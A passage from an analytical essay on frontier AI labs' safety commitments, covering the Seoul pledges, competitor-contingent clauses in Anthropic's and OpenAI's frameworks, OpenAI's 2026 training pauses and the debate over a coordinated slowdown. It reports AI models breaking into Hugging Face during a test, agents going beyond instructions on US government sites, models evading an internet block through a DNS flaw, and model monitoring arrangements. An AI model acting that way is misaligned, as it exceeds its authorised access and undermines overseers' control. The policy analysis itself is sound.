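The index's top ranking is more trustworthy than its exact grades, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the study of the White House promises, which used a different method. The index's grades for safety frameworks are weaker confirmation of the earlier scores by Stelling and colleagues, because the institute borrowed criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the organisation that produced those scores.

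### Whether defection spread

Eight signatories published nothing and suffered no penalty. By December 2025, none of the twelve companies with frameworks had withdrawn them, as they might have done if one company's defection led others to defect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI later published fuller versions, though by then they also had American and European legal deadlines to meet.

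Each company's own circumstances explain this better than imitation does. Three labs had frameworks before anyone asked for them, and Anthropic and OpenAI praised the Seoul agreement for promoting practices they already had. A large lab needs few resources to write a framework, so it gains almost nothing by dropping one because Samsung or Mistral has none. Some of the signatories that published nothing were also not close rivals of the leading labs.

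A promise to pause is different, because a lab that keeps it may fall months behind its competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the market gives others a reason to follow. One of the index's reviewers similarly wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The leading labs loosened their promises to pause, and some made them depend on what competitors do. That fits the argument, but the labs faced the same commercial pressure at the same time and might have retreated without watching each other.

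The failure to publish frameworks apparently didn't spread, but the retreat from costly promises may have. The theory of free riding would predict this, because a rival's defection matters most when the safeguard is expensive and the rival competes for the same customers.

### The case that the pledges worked

Supporters of the pledges can point to how quickly frameworks spread. Three labs had one before the Seoul summit, and ten months later twelve did. Some of the nine newcomers might have written one anyway, but the deadline is the most likely reason so many wrote them in that period. Several of the nine were not leading labs and had shown less interest in catastrophic risks.

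The frameworks then gave lawmakers a model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. METR sets passages from both beside the companies' policies, and the documents share many elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the Seoul pledges would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The White House commitments were also meant to last only until laws replaced them. If the aim is to prepare for legislation, a voluntary pledge can succeed even if many signatories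 ignore it, as long as enough of them develop a practice that a law can later impose on everyone.

This argument has two weaknesses. Lawmakers could have copied the three frameworks that existed before Seoul, so the pledges may only have made the practice look more normal. A law can also copy the weaknesses of a voluntary practice. If it requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and under those frameworks a company "may consider" a pause, the law doesn't oblige the company to pause. Stelling and colleagues think the current frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

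The pledges still gave critics a text to measure companies against. They made Mistral's lack of a framework a broken promise rather than an ordinary business decision, and several groups publicised it. Despite the publicity, Mistral had not published a framework by June 2026.

### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** Sixteen companies made promises to the White House and 20 at Seoul, but the danger comes mainly from the few that build the most capable models. DeepSeek and Alibaba belong in the count although they signed neither agreement.
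2. **Can defection be seen?** Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Whether it follows the framework is much harder to tell. Outside reviews of compliance would help, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission them, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).
3. **What does compliance cost?** A published policy costs a large company almost nothing. Good security and thorough tests cost more, and a decision not to release a model could cost a lab its place among the leaders.
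4. **How much harm can one defector do?** The signatories that published nothing did little visible damage to the membership. A single lab with a capable model and poor safeguards could still supply anyone who wanted to misuse it, whatever the others had signed.
5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** The agreements themselves relied on embarrassment. Governments have since stepped in by other means. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report.

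## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A competitor-contingent clause is a term in a safety framework that makes a safeguard depend on what rival labs do. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one. Both companies worried that they would hold back a dangerous model while a less careful competitor went ahead, but they addressed this differently. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training while its competitors continued, which provides some evidence about what a lab loses by pausing alone.

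### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and changed in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first such policy from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic later described its promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The safeguards had to be adequate for the model's abilities, and the promise applied whatever other companies did.

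Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same structure. For each dangerous ability, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it recommends for every frontier developer. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

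For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans are close to the industry-wide standard. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of mass casualties, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing filters and security, which it expects to meet that standard.

The gap between what developers should do and what Anthropic plans to do is much wider for a model that can automate AI research. A developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work and published reports on risk, but it doesn't guarantee that these will be enough.

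### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic still makes some promises about the higher standard, but they depend on what its competitors do. Appendix A of the policy sets them out as three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
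| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

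A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a combined ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

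The two promises to delay apply only to models powerful enough to transform AI research. Before a model reaches that threshold, only the third scenario can apply. It covers cases such as a rival having a better system for monitoring its models, and it requires effort rather than delay.

The first promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model while its nearest rival is a year behind. Anthropic must hold the model back until it can show that the risk is contained. If the rival catches up before then, the duty ends even though the model is no safer. The policy doesn't define a "significant lead" numerically, so Anthropic has to judge when it has lost one.

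### How one careless rival removes the duty to delay

Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models. Two rivals have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Anthropic isn't in the lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. It can't show that every rival has strong safeguards, so the second doesn't apply either. One defector is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty under Appendix A to delay its own model.

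Good conduct by most rivals doesn't make up for this. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards and proving it, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). The second promise becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier.

Anthropic may still pause in such a case. It says in the policy that it "would strongly consider" doing so, and it explained in an April update that it had always been free to pause (Anthropic, 2026). But readers of a safety framework mainly want to know what a company must do even when it doesn't want to.

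The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, normally approved by its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules require a company to explain its decision, and a determined company could follow all of them and still release the model.

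### OpenAI's permission to adjust

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

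The company added an exception in April 2025, when it announced the new version in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. The news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) lists four conditions. OpenAI must:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
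2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause letting OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause's conditions answer part of that criticism, because OpenAI can't act on mere suspicion that a rival has relaxed its own safeguards, and it must announce the change publicly. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

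The fourth condition may also allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a model with safeguards rated 2. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could go down to 3. A third lab with the same clause could then cite both and go down to 4.

How much the third condition restrains OpenAI depends on the type of harm. If anyone can already misuse the rival's model, a second weakly protected model may not add much danger, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the condition is met. But if OpenAI's own agents might break into other companies' computers, a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that risk. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would then increase the total risk, so the condition should rule them out.

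In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers had similar ones, and that its adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework, published the same month, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That wording contains no explicit exception for rivals, but a model is less likely to meet that threshold if a competitor has already released one with the same abilities.

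### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe. The argument has three steps, some stronger than others.

The argument starts from the claim that the danger depends on all developers, so the public should care about the total risk and not one company's share. This is largely true of misuse, because someone refused by one lab can try another, but less so of harm that a lab's models do on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. If OpenAI had stopped the test, it would have prevented the break-in whatever Anthropic or Google did. Yet Appendix A applies the same conditions to both kinds of danger.

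In the second step, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. These effects depend on how long the pause lasts. A lab six months ahead can pause for two months and still be in front, but one that pauses for two years may well become irrelevant.

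The second step also assumes that the lab making the argument is more careful than its rivals. Every lab may believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. If the labs are about equally careful, one dropping out might reduce the risk. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to four can lower the chance of disaster from 80 percent to 75 percent. That model doesn't cover the case Anthropic is worried about, in which the departing team was the safest.

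The conclusion is that a lab shouldn't promise to pause regardless of what others do. This follows if the only alternative is an indefinite pause. But Anthropic could have promised a short pause even without a lead, or a pause that ends when a rival releases a comparable model. Its first scenario already has a similar end condition. The argument therefore justifies some exception to the 2023 promise, but not necessarily one as broad as Appendix A.

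The argument also depends on rivals' conduct being fixed, but a lab may influence its rivals by making a demanding promise. The Seoul agreement, for instance, spread a practice that three labs had begun. Anthropic still hopes to influence the industry by setting an example, but it is unclear how far other labs would follow, since Anthropic has said it might not be able to sustain that example.

Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the July version still included that sentence. So it gave up the promise before it had required a long pause. This makes the decision look like a precaution for the company's benefit as much as the world's. But a company that waits until a model is ready and a rival is close has an even stronger motive to interpret its policy generously, which is one reason to change the rules early.

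### Whether anyone can hold a lab to its conditions

Critics can point out that Anthropic had already changed its policy when it was inconvenient. In its 2024 review, the company found that it had completed a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the new version, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand.

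The timing of the 2026 rewrite raises a similar question. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an important threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. It has since revised the new policy's definition of the threshold twice. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress doesn't count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

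A company that can redefine a threshold can also decide when its most demanding promises begin to apply, even if it acts in good faith. Anthropic's changes don't prove bad faith. It published each one with its reasons, and thresholds written in 2023 were unlikely to suit models built in 2026. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. Since April, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

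Outsiders have a limited role in that decision. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Otherwise, a review is optional unless the trust asks for one. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

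Anthropic relies more on its own staff. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. The utilities at INPO found that people who worked at Peach Bottom every day knew things that visiting inspectors had missed. But employees can't easily see inside a rival company, and two of the three scenarios depend on what every serious rival is doing.

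The hardest problem with conditional promises is that every lab can point to another to justify its own conduct. Suppose five labs have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can argue that its model adds almost nothing to the danger, because people could use the other four. Each may be right, even though the danger would disappear if all five labs withdrew their models. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge a serious risk even when its own contribution is small, so the public would at least learn of the danger the labs had created together.

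GovAI thinks the new reports are useful but notes that they still depend mostly on what the company reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about the limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. By this account, people who read the 2023 policy as an unbreakable promise misread it.

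That defence protects Anthropic from the charge of breaking its word, but if the exception was always there, the 2023 policy never offered much protection against a defector. GovAI makes the better point that a government can plan ahead if it knows a lab won't pause alone, but may wait too long to act if it relies on an empty promise.

### Rewarding a rival's care and matching its carelessness

Both clauses are attempts at conditional cooperation in a repeated game, but they reward different behavior. Under Anthropic's second scenario, a rival that invests in safety can lead Anthropic to match its effort, or even to delay. This gives the rival a reason to be careful and to publish proof. That reason is weak if the rival expects someone else to be careless, because Anthropic has no obligation until every relevant competitor qualifies.

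OpenAI's clause is closer to the threat that keeps companies in a price agreement, and it deters more if OpenAI responds quickly. In the earlier example, a response after six months instead of a year would cut the quitter's gain from 4 to 2. The threat is also believable because a lab saves money by relaxing its safeguards. But the public loses protection each time a lab carries out the threat, and the threat can't deter a rival that has no interest in the agreement.

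Neither clause works well if labs can't see each other's safeguards, but on paper OpenAI's is safer in that case. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards if it has no firm evidence that a rival is careless. Anthropic's second promise doesn't apply without strong evidence about its rivals, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

Much depends on how OpenAI interprets "rigorously confirm". Other labs can easily see what a rival releases but not its monitoring or security, so a careful lab that keeps quiet about its defences can look much like a careless one. Suppose five labs each independently have a 5 percent chance a year of wrongly concluding that a rival's safeguards are inadequate. The chance that at least one of them does so is 23 percent. If that lab then lowers its own safeguards, the others will have a real reason to lower theirs.

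Shared tests and outside audits would therefore help under either clause, by letting Anthropic recognise careful rivals and stopping OpenAI from reacting to a defection that hadn't happened. Anthropic says in its policy that having third parties judge all the relevant developers' safety arguments is probably the best way to carry out the industry-wide recommendations, and that national rules should be consistent with each other.

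### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless, but its hardest decision in 2026 was about its own models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid progress, called the break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reports.

OpenAI also found that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

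The company stopped different parts of its work on new models for different lengths of time, as its own accounts and press reports show. It never stopped all of that work at once.

| What stopped | When | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Immediately after the July break-in | A limited version fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
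| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the break-in | After two weeks |
| Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | August | As each project met them |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | 28 August |
| Training of the latest models | September | 1 October |

Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the first pause to isolate its research computers, test their defences and extend its monitoring. During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to see how its models behaved.

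The second pause followed reports that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. OpenAI announced the pause in late September and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expected to have to pause again.

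Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts this pause at 11 days, which would mean it began several days before the public heard about it. Experimental models had got around a block on internet access by using a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access by the time it told the public that training had resumed. The announcement came on 23 October, three weeks after the restart date Radar Digital gives.

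### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a dollar figure for monitoring but not for the requirements. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

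The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This extra load continues after a pause ends, so over a year it may well burden a company more than stopping for two weeks would.

The delay was short. Two weeks is about 15 percent of a three-month lead. OpenAI was also already planning to make Astra available soon when it published its safety findings on 1 September. The episode doesn't support the idea that a lab that pauses alone always loses its place at the frontier, but it provides little evidence about a pause of six months or a year.

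### Whether its rivals slowed down

Anthropic did not match the August pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, but neither was stopping altogether. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had little way to check. Axios notes that every major lab had recently reported cyber incidents.

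OpenAI paused some of its training while other developers, including Anthropic, went ahead. Anthropic's policy had described a similar situation, but with Anthropic as the developer that paused. OpenAI resumed once it judged its new safeguards good enough, without waiting for any rival to pause.

The US government didn't ask the other labs to stop either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay Astra. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.

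After its own decision to pause, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's view of lone pauses. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, called for shared limits on how far AI systems exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its decision to pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

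### The framework OpenAI is still rewriting

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This gap in its safeguards had nothing to do with a rival. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building.

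OpenAI changed its mind quickly. In May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it wanted rules that covered training as well as release. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards in research, internal use and public release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished replacement for the framework, so it is unclear whether it will keep the clause about less careful rivals.

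Who would apply the new rules is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Restraint before and after an accident

A company can justify a pause more easily after an accident than before one. OpenAI knew that its research computers were insecure, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, regulation and damage to its own systems, so it had a selfish reason to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

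Before an accident, a lab has to act on its own forecast of what a model might do. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model in this case because its forecast was wrong. A safety framework can't trigger a pause if the company underestimates the danger, whether or not its promise depends on what competitors do.

The Astra decision is better evidence of restraint before any harm occurs. OpenAI slowed the model's development because of what tests suggested it could do, as its framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* adds that in June, before the break-in, both OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened controls as their models approached the highest threshold for biology. But neither company halted development then, and OpenAI made its decision about Astra only weeks after the break-in, when the whole industry was paying attention. We can't tell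 whether it would have slowed down in a quieter year, or if the delay had threatened to last until a rival overtook it.

### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** Anthropic's main promises depend on every competitor that has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research. A single one without strong safeguards can release Anthropic from its duty to delay. One high-risk release by another frontier developer is enough to bring OpenAI's clause into play.
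2. **Can defection be seen?** A release is public, but outsiders can see little of a lab's monitoring, security or training. They generally learn of a pause when the lab announces it, and in the autumn of 2026 they apparently learned that one had ended three weeks late.
3. **What does compliance cost?** OpenAI lost two weeks of important training in the summer and about 11 days in September, and its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. No leading lab has tested what a much longer pause would cost.
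4. **How much harm can one defector do?** It can give dangerous help to anyone its rivals refuse. Where policies are conditional, it can also give those rivals a reason to lower their own safeguards or to go ahead with a model they would otherwise have delayed.
5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** The policies themselves provide for public explanations, approval by the board and reports from staff, and none of these punishes a rival. A law that makes a lab follow its own framework leaves the exceptions in place.

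## The 2026 attempt to agree on a slower pace

In 2026, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training. In the same months, people at several frontier labs tried to get all the labs to slow down so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea, but the head of Meta refused. An antitrust suit followed, and then a voluntary accord. Meta signed the accord, which doesn't limit any lab's pace.

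### What the employees asked for in July

Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June. Quartz (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wanted leading developers and governments to be able to slow or pause frontier AI together. Clark and Favaro were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

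On 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 of them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

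The signatories included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi reprinted a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, while xAI was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

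Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the petition was too mild. In the petition, society "may need" to buy time and the danger is "emerging risks", which could mean anything from a hacked company to human extinction. thezvi agreed that it was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures. Because of that ambiguity, the list of names doesn't show which of the people who wanted a plan would accept one that required sacrifices.

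Pachocki soon went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan quoted the passage on 6 September in *Pacing consensus* (2026). Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars were in place.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building the next generation, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, because a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done far more damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause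 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, while training continued. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weaker models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

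The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
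3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and called on governments to require it of the other labs. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. They would resemble INPO's inspectors in the nuclear industry, with the advantage of not being on loan from a competitor.

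The first step would let outsiders see whether a lab that had promised to slow down was doing so, but it wouldn't itself slow anyone down. The second step would limit the pace, and Amodei conceded that parts of it were legally difficult and would need government support.

### What each executive accepted

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied within hours that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, observed that Musk gave up nothing by writing those three words. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected these positions and those of the executives who disagreed.

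| Executive | View of a coordinated slowdown | What he offered or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, whatever others do |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, though progress would still be rapid | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed | Had suggested earlier that rivals review each other's new models for a week or two |
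| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | An industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees US brokers |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed pacing, but not under the control of a few companies | Liked the idea of embedded evaluators |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Refused | Each lab should set its own safe pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed | Each company should wait until its product is ready for the market |

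Altman therefore accepted the part of the plan that Anthropic had already adopted. The replies from Musk and Hassabis did not commit any company to anything. Four leading labs agreed that the industry should go more slowly, but they made no binding agreement to do so.

The US government could have supplied one, but President Trump quickly ruled that out. He said a slowdown would help China, and on 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The second step depended on government support, so his rejection may have damaged the plan more than any competitor could.

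### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Zuckerberg made his refusal public by 16 September. He wrote that labs already have good reason to go only as fast as they safely can, and that each can act on its own to make sure it does. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) describes this as the view that safety is up to each company. He also argued that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. His example was Meta, which had held back its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

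Zuckerberg repeated this position ten days later, saying that a worried company was free to pause and that demand pushed companies towards safety (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) places him close to Huang, who had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". But the two positions differ a little, because a lab that holds back a model for months isn't running as fast as it can.

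Zuckerberg's argument has considerable merit. OpenAI had just stopped some of its training without waiting for anyone else, and businesses don't want to buy an agent that might break into other companies' computers. Amodei also relies on market forces. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became more interested in those practices.

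Both men think competition can reward safety, but they disagree about whether it does so enough. The events of 2026 support Amodei's view. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. All of this happened under the incentives that Zuckerberg described. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The incentives may still have made such incidents rarer, and they probably contributed to OpenAI's pauses afterwards.

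Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If its agents caused $300 billion in damage, roughly the scale of Amodei's botnet, it could in principle pay for all of it. If they caused $14 trillion in damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss and others would bear the rest. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore deter the accidents that labs expect soon reasonably well, but it gets weaker as the possible disaster grows.

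A lab can pause alone, but how much it loses by doing so depends on what its rivals do. Nolan reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down by itself. Altman accepted that safety work would slow OpenAI down and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Meta's delay of Muse is weak evidence either way, because companies delay products for many reasons and outsiders can't tell how long Meta would have waited for safety alone.

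### What kind of defector Meta is

A defector is a firm that doesn't apply the standard, so whether Meta is one depends on which standard we mean. If the standard is a set of safeguards, such as tests and monitoring, a lab that applies them on its own hasn't defected, even if it opposes coordination. Meta does apply some, though its D+ in the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that it does so less thoroughly than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the standard is a shared limit on pace, Meta is an outsider despite its safeguards.

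A lab that stays outside an agreement weakens a limit on pace more than it weakens safeguards. Suppose the leading labs are a year ahead of Meta and agree to work at half speed, while Meta continues at full speed. After two years, the leaders have made one year's progress and Meta has made two, so Meta has caught up. From then on, the most advanced models improve at Meta's pace. The slowdown has delayed progress by one year, because the leaders took two years to reach a point they could have reached in one.

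A stricter limit would not produce a longer delay. If the leaders slowed to a quarter of their normal speed, Meta would catch up after 16 months instead of two years. By then the leaders would have made four months' progress instead of the 16 they would have made at normal speed, which is again a delay of one year. However much the members slow down, they can gain only as much time as the fastest outsider is behind. They would get Amodei's extra year or two only if every outsider were at least that far behind or joined.

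The calculation assumes that the outsider's speed doesn't depend on the leaders. In practice, followers hire the leaders' staff, read their papers and learn from their models, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers probably would too. The calculation also assumes that the leaders keep their promise as a rival catches up. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, for example, the company's duty to delay lapses once it loses its lead.

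Meta at least refused openly, so the other labs could take its refusal into account before they gave anything up. They couldn't have done that if Zuckerberg had also posted his approval and then carried on as before. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July petition, but that doesn't strictly conflict with the company's refusal. A person can want the government to develop a way to slow AI and still think that each company should decide for itself when to slow down.

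### The antitrust problem

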